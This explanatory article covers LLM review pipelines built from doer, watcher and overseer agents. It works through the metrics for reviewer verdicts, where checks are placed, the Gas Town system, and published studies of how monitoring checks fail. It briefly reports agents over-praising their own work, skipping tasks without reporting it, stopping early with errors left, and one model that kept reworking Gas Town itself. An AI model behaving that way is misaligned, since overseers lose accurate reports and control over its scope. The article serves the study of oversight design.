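# Doer, watcher and overseer agents: how LLM review pipelines work, what they catch and why their results vary

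## What are doer, watcher and overseer agents?

Doer, watcher and overseer agents are programs built on large language models that split a task into three jobs. The doer produces the work, the watcher checks it, and the overseer, which may also be a person, gives final approval. Developers use them mostly to write and review code. Researchers have also tried them on olympiad mathematics, proofs in statistics papers and simulated supply chains.

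### Language models, tokens and temperature

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on a vast collection of texts to predict the next word, as AI21's *Large Language Models* explains. Before the model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about four characters. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software samples one, meaning it picks one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

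Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*, the program picks that token with a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose a reviewing model is about to write its decision, and at temperature 1 "accept" has a probability of 60% and "reject" 40%. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at temperature 2 it becomes 55 to 45. At temperature 0 the program takes the most probable token, here "accept". Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies, because the computers that run the model can introduce small numerical differences. In real reviews, the model usually writes out its reasons before it decides, and every token of those reasons is also a draw.

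Some recent models do not let developers set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a developer sends. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a separate effort setting, which controls how deeply the model thinks before it answers.

### From a model to a pipeline of agents

A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools, such as a file editor, a web search or a program that runs tests. A workshop vocabulary from the University of Delaware defines tool calling as a process in which the model writes a structured request and the surrounding system carries it out. The system then adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there.

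An agent is a model that does this in a loop until some condition stops it. This is roughly the definition in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide that many later designs follow. Other definitions exist. In a short note on the guide, also titled *Building effective agents*, Willison complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else means the same thing by it.

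*Sherlock* (2025) describes a pipeline of several agents as a graph in which each node is a subtask that one agent handles, and each edge carries that agent's output to the next. Each agent often has its own context window, which Anthropic's *Glossary* defines as the text that a model can refer back to while it generates new text. A reviewing agent with a separate context has only what the pipeline passes to it and what it can look up with its own tools.

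### The three roles in one example

For example, an online shop's checkout page might crash when a customer removes the last item from the basket. The doer reads the bug report and finds the function that adds up the bill. Its draft is an edit that makes the function return zero for an empty basket.

The watcher receives the bug report and the draft, then either accepts the draft or rejects it with a critique. Suppose the doer's edit fixes the crash but also drops the delivery charge from every other order. A competent watcher rejects the draft and points out the missing charge, and the doer writes a new version. This could go on indefinitely, so builders limit the number of rounds.

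When the watcher accepts an edit, the overseer receives it, usually with the watcher's verdict, and decides whether to merge it into the code that the shop runs. The merge is a gate, a point that work passes only with an accept verdict. Many pipelines have no overseer, or have a person in that role. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, only humans can grant certain approvals.

A doer may be a poor judge of its own edit. In a post on building applications over several hours of unattended work, an engineer at Anthropic reported that agents tend to praise their own output confidently, even when a human would find it mediocre. A separate evaluator was also too lenient at first, but the engineer found it far easier to tune the evaluator to be sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. This is one engineer's experience with one family of models, and the post gives no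 controlled measurement of the effect.

A program has to extract the verdict from the watcher's text, and it can record an acceptance that the watcher didn't give. In the sample code of Letta's *The producer-reviewer pattern*, the loop ends with an approval if the letters "accept" appear anywhere in the reviewer's message, so a review that called a draft "unacceptable" would approve it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted empty or unreadable reviews as acceptances, and for one of his three reviewers these made up 16% of all reviews.

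"Doer, watcher and overseer" is a descriptive label, and the literature has no standard names for the three roles. Tanveer uses executor and reviewer, Letta uses producer and reviewer, Anthropic uses generator and evaluator, and Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, uses maker and checker. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a critic in the watcher's role. *KAPPA* (2026), a kit for checking statistical proofs, passes each result through a drafter, a gate, a prover and an auditor, and no agent reviews its own work.

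The overseer's name is the least settled of the three. In Cloudflare's *Agentic patterns*, the nearest equivalent is a "technical lead" model that condenses three parallel code reviews into one summary but does not approve anything itself. The word "watcher" can also mislead. In Bernstein's *Opt-in LLM watcher*, the documentation of a program that coordinates agents, the watcher turns the event log into short notes for people and does not judge the work.

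### The human practices behind the idea

Banks have long used the same division, called "maker and checker" or the four-eyes principle. One employee enters a transaction and a second must authorise it. The wider principle is separation of duties, which spreads a task and its permissions over several people so that no one person can commit fraud or carry an error through to the end. The US Air Force applies a strict version to its Minuteman missiles. Each of the two launch officers can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the authentication codes, and the two launch keys turn in slots too far apart for one person to turn both. Software teams use a milder version, code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it joins the shared code. Doer and watcher agents copy code review most directly, and Anthropic's engineer made this comparison himself.

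These practices provide two kinds of protection, one of which comes from dividing authority. *L3M* applies this division to agents. In one of its patterns, one agent builds a program but cannot run it, and another runs the program but cannot change it. The computer enforces this rule, so the protection doesn't depend on either agent's judgment.

The other kind comes from a second judgment, and here the human practices rest on two assumptions that agents may not meet.

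The first is that the checker errs independently of the maker. Suppose a clerk gets 2 payments in 100 wrong and a checker misses one error in ten. Then 2 payments in 1,000 go out wrong. If the errors instead come from a confusing form that both employees misread in the same way, the checker catches none of them and 20 payments in 1,000 go out wrong. Institutions try to secure independence by keeping people apart. German banking rules, for instance, require risk control to be separate from the trading departments up to and including the management board. Separating two agents does less to make their errors independent. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, points out that a verifier from the same model family as the generator, or with similar training data or prompts, shares blind spots with it, so the verifier reliably fails to catch certain errors that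 the generator tends to produce.

The second assumption is that the checker can see the evidence. A bank's checker can compare the payment with the invoice. A watcher may receive the full record of what the doer did or only the finished edit, and *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* treats these as separate designs. Tanveer's reviewers received only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, because longer inputs had exceeded a provider's usage limit. An overseer may have even less direct access to the evidence. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents and asked an auditor model which step had introduced a fault. When the auditor read the agents' reports, which included their own suspicions, 95% of the time it named a step that one of them had already proposed. Arslan concludes that such an audit layer needs evidence sufficiently independent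 of the conclusions it is supposed to verify.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

Suppose a doer produces 100 edits, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and a watcher accepts or rejects each one. The watcher rejects 14 of the wrong edits and 4 of the correct ones.

| | Watcher accepts | Watcher rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong drafts | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

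Five quantities describe this table:

- Initial accuracy, *p*, is the share of drafts that are correct before any review: 80/100, or 0.8.
- Recall, *s*, is the share of wrong drafts that the watcher rejects: 14/20, or 0.7.
- The false-accept rate, α, is the share of wrong drafts that the watcher accepts: 6/20, or 0.3. It always equals 1 − *s*.
- The false-rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct drafts that the watcher rejects: 4/80, or 0.05.
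- Reviewer precision is the share of rejections that point to a real error: 14/18, or about 0.78.

The overseer receives the 82 accepted drafts, of which 76 (93%) are correct, compared with 80% without a watcher. This improvement applies only to the accepted drafts. When the doer revises the 18 rejected drafts, it may fix the 14 wrong ones, but it may also damage the 4 that were correct.

Recall alone is not enough to judge a watcher, because one that rejected everything would have a recall of 1. Tanveer had one model solve 100 olympiad problems, of which it got 52 right, and then gave the same solutions to different reviewers. When the model reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 41 of the 48 wrong ones, a recall of 0.85, but also 18 of the 52 correct ones. A reviewer from another model family rejected only 27 of the wrong solutions and one correct one. Reviewer precision was 69% for self-review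 and 96% for the other model, so the two measures rank these reviewers in opposite orders. These percentages are rough because the experiment used only 100 problems from one narrow band of difficulty.

Precision has a weakness too, because it depends on the doer as well as the watcher. It equals (1 − *p*)*s* / ((1 − *p*)*s* + *pf*). If the same watcher, with *s* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.05, reviews 1,000 drafts from a better doer that is correct 95% of the time, it rejects 35 of the 50 wrong drafts and about 48 of the 950 correct ones. Precision falls from 78% to 42%, so most of the watcher's objections are now mistaken.

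Calculating any of the five figures also requires knowing which drafts are correct. Tanveer could compare numerical answers with a reference that the reviewers never received. A live pipeline has no such reference, so its builders can count acceptances and rejections but cannot fill in the rows of the table without checking a sample of drafts by other means.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

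People often use the word "reliable" to mean that the work is right, that the verdict on it is right, or that either would be the same on a second run. One of these can be true when another is false.

The edit that fixes the crash but drops the delivery charge is wrong, so the watcher's verdict is right only if it rejects the edit. Replacing the watcher with a deterministic check would not guarantee a correct verdict. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in checks, notes that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". For example, an automatic test that only empties the basket and looks for a crash would accept this edit on every run, so its verdict would be repeatable but wrong each time.

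When a pipeline is run a second time, the doer may write a different edit, and the watcher may reach a different verdict even on the same edit. Someone who reruns the whole pipeline and gets a rejection instead of an approval cannot tell which caused the change. Tanveer separated the two by having the executor solve each problem once and giving every reviewer the same solution.

The rates in the table leave this question open. An α of 0.3 means that 6 of the 20 wrong edits pass, which could happen in different ways. The watcher might accept the same 6 edits on every run. Or each of the 20 might have a 30% chance of passing each review, in which case about 6 would again pass a second review, but only about 2 of them would be the same edits as before. Han's theory covers both cases, and mixtures of them, by letting α vary from one wrong draft to the next. Distinguishing them takes at least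 two verdicts on each draft.

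## How is such a pipeline built, and where do the checks go?

An ordinary program, or sometimes another model, decides which agent runs next and what text it receives. For the checkout bug, the loop could look like this in pseudocode:

```
draft = doer(task)
repeat at most 3 times:
    review = watcher(task, draft)
    if review is unreadable:
        start the next round with the same draft
    if review accepts:
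        decision = overseer(task, draft, review)
        if decision approves:
            merge draft and stop
        critique = decision.reasons
    else:
        critique = review.critique
    draft = doer(task, draft, critique)
hand the task, the last draft and all critiques to a person
```

In this loop the watcher reviews every revised draft except one written in the third round, which goes straight to a person. Some pipelines never review a revision. In Tanveer's, the executor revised once after a rejection, and that revision became the final answer. Skipping the second review makes an experiment easier to interpret, but a live pipeline that did so would miss a revision that made a correct draft wrong.

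The limit of three rounds is arbitrary. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing mathematical proofs that stops when its verifier certifies the proof or when the number of attempts exceeds a limit the user can set.

The last line of the loop matters because agents left alone do not always report their failures. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, used agents to translate a reference work of mathematical formulas into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They warn that an agent without gates may use many tokens while stuck on one problem, or skip work without reporting it. In their pipeline, every formula must either pass a gate or go into a file with the reason it failed. Auditor agents then read these files, fix simple mistakes such as a wrong convention, and prepare the harder cases for a person. Any statement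 they edit must pass the checks again. Only a person can certify a statement that fails the checks, for instance because the printed source contains a misprint.

### What each role sees, does and returns

A common division looks like this, although pipelines differ in every cell:

| Role | Sees | May do | Must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doer | Task, its last draft, the critique | Read, edit, run tests | A complete draft |
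| Watcher | Task and draft, sometimes tool logs or the doer's reasoning | Read, sometimes run tests | A verdict, with reasons for a rejection |
| Overseer | Task, draft and the watcher's verdict | Read, approve, merge | An approval, or reasons for refusing |

Changing the watcher's input can change its verdicts even when the model stays the same. With a long prompt, Tanveer's weakest reviewer returned mostly empty text. With a shorter one, it wrote fluent, hedged prose and accepted almost everything. Mei and Douglas had two models judge the same translations, first one per call and then in batches of 16. Batching saves calls, but on their main dataset it raised the share of accepted translations that were wrong from 15.7% to 22.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 31.0% to 35.2% for Opus 4.6. The share also rose for both models on the other two labelled datasets.

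A doer's comments describe what it meant to write and may distract the watcher from what it actually wrote. One of Mei and Douglas's checks removes the comments. One agent then translates the bare Lean code back into English, and a second agent compares the English with the original formula. Using two agents is meant to keep a single agent from noticing a mismatch and ignoring it.

Most designs also limit what the watcher can do. The verifier in Ax-Prover can open and compile the proof file but is not allowed to change the proof. A watcher that edits the draft becomes a second doer, and nobody reviews its edits unless the pipeline has another check. Self-refinement, one of the methods *Sherlock* compares, goes further by having a single model criticise and rewrite its own output.

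### Routing, verdicts and critiques

In the pseudocode above, fixed rules determine the next step, so the same verdict always has the same consequence. A language model can choose the next step instead. In Ax-Prover, a model called the Orchestrator passes the verifier's errors to the proving agent and ends the task. A model can turn a long error log into useful feedback, but its choices are sampled, so two runs can also diverge at this step.

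A structured verdict, such as a field with a few permitted values, lets the routing rule act without searching prose for the word "accept". Mei and Douglas's judges choose between "faithful", "divergent" and "uncertain", and give reasons for the last two. The "uncertain" option lets the pipeline send doubtful cases to a person instead of making the judge guess. A numeric verdict can still be ambiguous. The Lean tool in Ax-Prover returns 0 for a clean result, 1 for an error and 2 for a warning, but a warning can mean either untidy style or a missing part of the proof. Breen and colleagues therefore also search the file for `sorry`, which marks an unproven step in Lean.

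A critique can name a problem, locate it or supply a fix. Tanveer cites work by Tyen and colleagues, who found that models struggle to find logical mistakes but correct them reliably when given their location. Even when a critique supplies a fix, the next agent may not apply it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, placed automatic gates between agents that write financial reports. The gates marked wrong figures and instructed the next agent to use corrected ones. In 87 of 266 interventions, the agent removed the wrong figure without adding the correct one. Singh and Pawar expect that writing the correct value directly into the agent's context would prevent many of these omissions, but they did not test it.

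### What to do with an unreadable review

Some reviews come back empty, cut off or without a verdict, and the pipeline needs a rule for handling them. Tanveer counted them as acceptances. At first, a provider's limit of 8,000 tokens per minute caused the loss of gpt-oss-20b's reviews on 29% of the problems. Shortening the input reduced this to 16% in the final run, and the other two reviewers had no unreadable reviews.

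So 16 of the 72 solutions that gpt-oss-20b "accepted" had received no decision. If Tanveer had counted unreadable reviews as rejections, the model's recall could have risen from 0.56 to as much as 0.90, or its false-rejection rate from 2% to as much as 33%, depending on which solutions those 16 were. The line of code that handles unreadable reviews, which few readers would notice, can therefore determine whether a reviewer rejects few solutions or many.

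When a review returns no verdict, counting it as an acceptance lets through unchecked work, while counting it as a rejection sends the doer back to revise without a critique. In the pseudocode, the same draft is reviewed again, and a person is brought in if the review keeps failing. Mei and Douglas use a strict default, labeling every statement "unverified" until it passes. But the numerical check, described below, only has to report no failure. It cannot evaluate some statements, such as those with infinite sums, so these can still become "verified" based on the models' judgment alone.

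### Readers, tools and programs as watchers

A watcher that only reads the draft can judge whether it is plausible and consistent. To test how well this works, Singh and Pawar inserted 346 wrong numbers into figures extracted from company filings and asked five models to find them without access to the filings. The models found between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. Four of the models were also compared by type of number, and they found 71 to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A cost that is 13% too high looks normal for a large company, so reading the draft more carefully will not expose the error.

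*Sherlock* compares several methods for this kind of review, including self-refinement, a separate judge, a debate between models and a vote over repeated answers. A single check made a step up to 53 times as expensive and up to 29 times as long. The more expensive methods were not always more accurate, and some checks lowered accuracy.

A watcher with tools can gather its own evidence. In Ax-Prover, the proving agent first sketches a proof in ordinary language. It then turns each step into a Lean statement that ends in the placeholder `sorry`, and replaces the placeholders with proofs one at a time. The verifier compiles the finished file in Lean, which checks that every step follows, and accepts the proof only if no errors or placeholders remain.

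Breen and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the verifier even though the proving agent has the same compiler. The proving agent can run out of steps and return an unfinished proof, and it sometimes stops early although errors remain. The verifier therefore needs no more mathematical knowledge than the prover, because its job is to make sure that the proof is compiled and that the pipeline acts on the result. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent that has a test suite but may not run it.

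The third kind of watcher is a program, such as a compiler or test suite, with no model to interpret the result. It takes few resources to run and its results are repeatable, but it checks for a narrower range of problems.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can verify that a proof supports a statement, but not that the statement is the one intended. When a model translates a theorem into Lean, it may change a sign, lose a condition or add assumptions that contradict each other, and the resulting statement may still have a valid proof.

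Mei and Douglas combined three checks for this problem. First, language models compare the Lean statement with the original, both directly and through the English back-translation. Second, a numerical check samples points and calculates both sides of a formula to see if they agree. Third, a vacuity check looks for statements that are only vacuously true. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and tries the same proof again. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't depend on the conclusion, usually because the assumptions contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction.

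They tested the combination on three datasets with labels for correct and incorrect translations:

| Dataset | Method | Wrong statements among those accepted | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own formula library | Combined checks | 5 of 105 (4.8%) | 45.1% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 28 of 178 (15.7%) | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation (graduate mathematics) | Combined checks | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 38.4% |
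| | GPT-5.5 alone | 10 of 227 (4.4%) | 11.4% |
| ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics) | Combined checks | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 14.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 26 of 176 (14.8%) | 8.0% |

The third column divides by the number of accepted statements, whereas the false-accept rate α divides by the number of all wrong statements. The formula library contained 289 wrong statements, so α was 5/289, or 1.7%, for the combined checks and 28/289, or 9.7%, for GPT-5.5 alone.

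Part of this gain comes from the design. The combined method includes GPT-5.5's own inspection and adds more ways to reject, so it should accept fewer errors. It also flags many more correct statements, almost half of them in the formula library. Mei and Douglas accept these false alarms because their auditor agents can sort them out, but a team without such help might not accept them.

Better evidence for the program-based checks is that they caught errors everyone else had missed. In Beyond Compilation, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that the dataset had labelled correct, and expert review confirmed a real defect in all 41. But on a set of research-level projects, 4 of its 12 flags were false alarms, caused by mistakes in connecting the checker to the projects' definitions. The vacuity check raised 23 flags in Beyond Compilation, 10 of them false alarms.

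One of the missed errors concerned the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics. The source lists these zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increased. No complete list of the zeros can satisfy that assumption. Only the vacuity check caught the error. The proof compiled, and every language-model judge accepted the translation.

In another case the translation was faithful, but the original claim was false. It stated that a single constant *C* bounds the error of certain approximations to a function near zero. For the exponential function, one of these bounds requires |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|², and hence *C* ≥ 1/|*z*|, for every *z* between 0 and 1. No constant satisfies this, because 1/|*z*| grows without bound as *z* approaches 0. The numerical check found the counterexample, but comparing the translation with its source would not reveal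 the error, because the two agree.

These checks also have blind spots. The numerical check samples a limited number of points, so it can miss an error at an isolated value. It can also miss that a Lean statement covers a smaller range than the original. The main part of the vacuity check needs a finished proof. Software tests are limited too, because they cover only the cases somebody thought to include, such as the empty basket in the checkout example.

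### Gas Town, a full pipeline

Gas Town, which the programmer Steve Yegge launched in January 2026, combines most of these parts and can run 20 to 30 coding agents at once. The user tells a coordinating agent called the Mayor what to build. The Mayor splits the request into tasks, and worker agents called Polecats carry them out.

Each project also has a Witness, which looks for stuck Polecats and either nudges them or hands their task to a fresh session. It does not judge drafts, as a watcher does. The Deacon patrols all projects and handles problems that a single Witness cannot solve. Neither agent's documented duties include reviewing code.

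The Refinery is the gate. Polecats never add their changes directly to the main code. The Refinery collects finished changes into a batch, runs the project's checks on all of them together and merges the batch if the checks pass. If they fail, it divides the batch and tests the parts until it has isolated the bad change. With one bad change among eight, repeated halving takes about three more test runs. The Refinery then merges the good changes and repairs the bad one or sends it back for another attempt.

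An agent that cannot continue reports the problem with a severity level. The report goes through the Deacon and the Mayor and, if necessary, to the Overseer (the project's name for the human user), who deals mostly with exceptions. In the documented process, a change that passes the Refinery's checks can reach the main code without a person's approval.

The commentary *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town* describes the original design as having no logic in code and requiring an agent to use tokens for every decision. In the version released in April 2026, however, an ordinary program at the bottom of the monitoring chain sends a signal every three minutes.

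Yegge calls the principle behind the system "nondeterministic idempotence". An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, like pressing the button for a lift that is already on its way. Agents don't meet this definition, because a second attempt may produce different code. The guarantee in Gas Town's glossary is weaker: a workflow will eventually finish even if single steps fail or give varying results. The system stores tasks and progress in Git, the software programmers use to record versions of their code, so when a session crashes, the next one can read the stored state and continue.

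Klabnik's *How to think about Gas Town* compares this with Erlang, a programming language whose supervisor processes restart other processes that fail. He also calls the project "aggressively not rigorous", although he had not tried it.

The promise covers completion but not correctness, which depends on the checks the Refinery runs. It also assumes that another attempt has a fair chance of success. If each attempt finishes a task with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of finishing within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.5, five attempts are enough 97% of the time. If *q* is close to zero, restarting agents mostly wastes tokens.

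Something like this seems to have happened when the underlying model changed. In February 2026, Yegge told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 was the model that "got Gas Town launched". In May, when a company released a hosted version, he still wrote in *Steve's Press* that most of the architecture was stable. But by August, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that the system worked brilliantly up to Opus 4.6 and fell apart with 4.7. He said the newer model always had "just two more things" to do and kept adjusting Gas Town itself, so the system never became ready for real work. He added that Gas Town had other problems, and that he had only ever used it to build itself.

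This is its creator's recollection, without measurements, and it does not establish that the model was the cause. But it does point to a gap in this kind of monitoring, because a Witness looks for agents that have stopped making progress and may miss one that is busy with the wrong job.

### One check at the end, or several along the way

The Refinery checks a change just before the merge. This works well if an error is still visible by then, but in a longer chain, later agents may build on an early mistake and hide it.

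Singh and Pawar studied a chain of four agents that turns company filings into a financial report. The first extracts figures, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes the text, and the fourth reviews it for consistency without seeing the filings. After the first step, the researchers replaced correct figures with wrong ones, in one example changing a cost of $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the third attributes the increase to supply-chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the paragraph, which is well argued but explains an increase that did not happen.

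They then compared three arrangements, using 346 inserted errors in 140 reports. The checks were programs that compared numbers in the text with reference values.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate after every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

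Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, because earlier steps destroy the evidence a final check needs. Their separate measurements give this some support. When GPT-4o read the text after each step without the filings, it detected 72.0% of the errors after the first agent and 50.9% after the last.

The comparison in the table, however, does not test timing alone. The gates passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could detect errors but not correct them, so it could not be expected to reduce errors whenever it ran. In the separate measurements, a program that compared numbers still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text, down from 91.9% after the first step. A final check of that kind might have removed many of them if it could have sent the report back for revision.

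The claim that 89.3% of errors escape at the last handoff has a similar problem. The figure comes from the third gate, which flagged only 10.7% of the errors, but the first two gates had already removed most of them. The first gate alone caught 75.4%, and all three together caught 76.9%. In this setting, a single early gate caught nearly all the detected errors. That result is useful, but it is partly a product of the design, since every error entered just before that gate.

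The benchmark also supplied the gates with the correct values, an advantage few live pipelines have. Only one of the gates' 266 interventions was a false alarm. The lower consistency score came mainly from the gaps left by removed figures. The model that scored the reports had no information about which figures were true, so it could rate a smooth report built on a false number above an accurate one with a gap.

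*Sherlock* gives a different order of priority. It tested more than 100 workflows by inserting faults at each step in turn, which altered the instructions, removed context or replaced the output. It then measured how much worse the final result became on average for each step. The tests ran at temperature 0 to reduce random variation. Faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in between mattered less because later agents often corrected them, although steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable than others.

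*Sherlock* turns this into a simple rule for placing a limited number of checks. The first check goes to the last step, the second to the first step, and the rest to the intermediate steps with the most inputs. This gave better accuracy than placing the same number of checks evenly or at random.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Every error in the financial reports came from the first step, so an early gate had the best chance of catching them. *Sherlock* put errors at every step, including the last, where an early gate could not catch them and no later agent could repair them. Its checks could also replace a bad output. This suggests checking figures or instructions before other agents build on them, and keeping a final check for mistakes made at the end. Both checks need a way to send errors back to an agent that can fix them.

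*Sherlock* also chooses which kind of check to use. For each task, a small trained model scores each method by its estimated gain in accuracy minus its cost, with the cost multiplied by a weight the user sets, and picks the method with the highest score. Across three benchmarks for reasoning, mathematics and code, the full system raised accuracy by 18.3% on average over the same workflows without checks. The agents that did the work used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and checks may improve accuracy less with stronger models.

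Waiting for checks takes time, so *Sherlock* starts the next steps while a check is still running. If the check then substantially changes the output, the system discards the later work and redoes it. For instructions and tool use, it compares the wording of the original and revised outputs to decide whether to restart. For code and mathematics, that comparison was no better than chance at telling whether two answers were equivalent, so any revision triggers a restart. Starting steps early made the last check finish 22 to 49% sooner on average, depending on the benchmark. This approach suits work that can be discarded, such as a calculation or a draft, but a payment or an email would need to be checked before the agent sends it.

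## Does a watcher's review improve the doer's work?

A rejection improves the work only if the draft is wrong, the doer changes it, and the change makes it right. These steps are detection, uptake and repair, and a pipeline can do well at one and badly at the next. A rejection can also do harm if the doer changes a draft that was correct.

### A formula for final accuracy

Suppose the watcher reviews each draft once and the doer revises each rejected draft once. Accepted drafts stay as they are, and every revision is final. Two new quantities describe what happens after a rejection:

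- *d* is the share of falsely rejected correct drafts that end up wrong.
- *r* is the share of rightly rejected wrong drafts that end up correct.

A share *p* of all drafts starts out correct. The watcher rejects a fraction *f* of these, and a fraction *d* of the rejected ones end up wrong, which leaves *p*(1 − *f*·*d*) correct. Of the share 1 − *p* that starts out wrong, the watcher rejects a fraction *s*, and the doer repairs a fraction *r* of those. Together this gives:

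final accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*·*d*) + (1 − *p*)·*s*·*r*

In the earlier example of 100 edits, 80 were correct, and the watcher rejected 14 wrong edits and 4 correct ones. If the doer repairs 7 of the 14 and spoils 1 of the 4, the final number of correct edits is 80 + 7 − 1 = 86.

Uptake affects both *r* and *d*. A doer that ignores most critiques has a low *r* because it leaves errors in place, and a low *d* because it keeps its correct answers.

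Review raises accuracy only when it repairs more wrong drafts than it spoils correct ones, which happens when (1 − *p*)·*s*·*r* is greater than *p*·*f*·*d*. A better doer leaves fewer wrong drafts to repair and more correct ones to spoil, so a watcher that improves a weak doer's accuracy can lower a strong doer's.

### One set of drafts, three reviewers

Tanveer's experiment with 100 olympiad problems gives a value for every term in the formula. The doer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 52 problems right. Three models then reviewed the same drafts: the doer's own model, the mid-sized gpt-oss-20b from another family, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can solve almost none of these problems itself.

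| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| – repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct drafts rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| – made wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

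For self-review, *f* = 18/52, *d* = 3/18, *s* = 41/48 and *r* = 9/41. The formula gives 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, or 52 − 3 + 9 = 58 answers.

With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, 12 answers went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. If review were equally likely to fix or spoil an answer, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 2,000 experiments (p = 0.0005). Self-review fixed 9 answers and spoiled 3. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so Tanveer does not claim that self-review helped.

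Self-review found more errors than review by gpt-oss-20b but led to fewer corrected answers. One reason may be that the two reviewers rejected different drafts. The extra drafts rejected in self-review probably included answers to problems that the doer could not solve even after being told its answer was wrong. Of all the answers the doer changed, 9 of 35 became correct after self-review and 12 of 24 after review by gpt-oss-20b, a difference that was not statistically significant.

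Self-review also looks safer in the table than it was. The reviewer rejected 18 of the 52 correct drafts, but the doer kept its answer in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it changed its answer to a wrong one. One correct answer was 17, and the doer changed it to 7 after the reviewer cited a theorem about circles in a triangle to argue that the number must be smaller.

If the doer had accepted all 18 false rejections and made each of those correct drafts wrong, its final accuracy would have been 43%. Also fixing the nine wrong drafts it left unchanged would have raised that only to 52%. The correct answers survived because the doer resisted false rejections, so the same reviewer might lower accuracy when paired with a more compliant model.

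A better doer could cause the same problem. If the other rates stayed the same, self-review would stop helping once the doer got about 76% of its drafts right, and would lower the accuracy of a doer that got 90% right to about 87%. In practice the other rates would change with the doer, so these figures are only illustrative.

Llama 3.1 8B's reviews changed no final answers and doubled token use. In one case, the model restated the doer's reasoning and approved an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133. Its reviews also changed with the length of the prompt, so this result may not hold for other prompts.

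The experiment covers one doer, one round of revision and one run at a temperature of 0.7. All the problems have numerical answers, which excludes proofs, and the reviewers saw only the end of each solution. Tanveer's data support the claim that review by gpt-oss-20b was better than no review, but not that it was better than self-review, because the difference between 64% and 58% is not significant (p-value 0.238). His reviewers also differed in family and ability, so he could not separate the effects of the two.

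### Correct critiques that change nothing

Tanveer's doer usually changed its answer when gpt-oss-20b rejected a wrong draft. In *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the doer mostly kept its answer after such a rejection. That experiment used 4,181 problems from Omni-MATH, the collection from which Tanveer drew his 100, and used gpt-oss-120b for every role, at temperature 0.

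One design was a pipeline with a planner, a doer and a dedicated reviewer. The other was an open discussion among three equal agents, who shared a current answer and could submit it only when all three approved. An evaluator with access to the reference answer marked each submission right or wrong, and the agents could try again after a wrong one.

| | Dedicated reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
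| Reviewer precision | 0.861 | 0.644 |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer was correct | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy, including retries | 85.2% | 89.2% |

A critique counts as "useful" here if the evaluator's judgment later confirmed it. The dedicated reviewer's objections were correct more often, but two thirds of its useful critiques had no effect on the next answer. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one.

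Low uptake explains only part of the difference in repair. Dividing the third row by the second gives the chance that a changed answer was correct, about 15% with the dedicated reviewer and 31% in open discussion. So the doer in the pipeline acted on useful critiques about a third as often as in open discussion, and its changes were correct about half as often. Yang and colleagues emphasize uptake, where the gap is larger, but the repair rates would still have differed if uptake had been equal.

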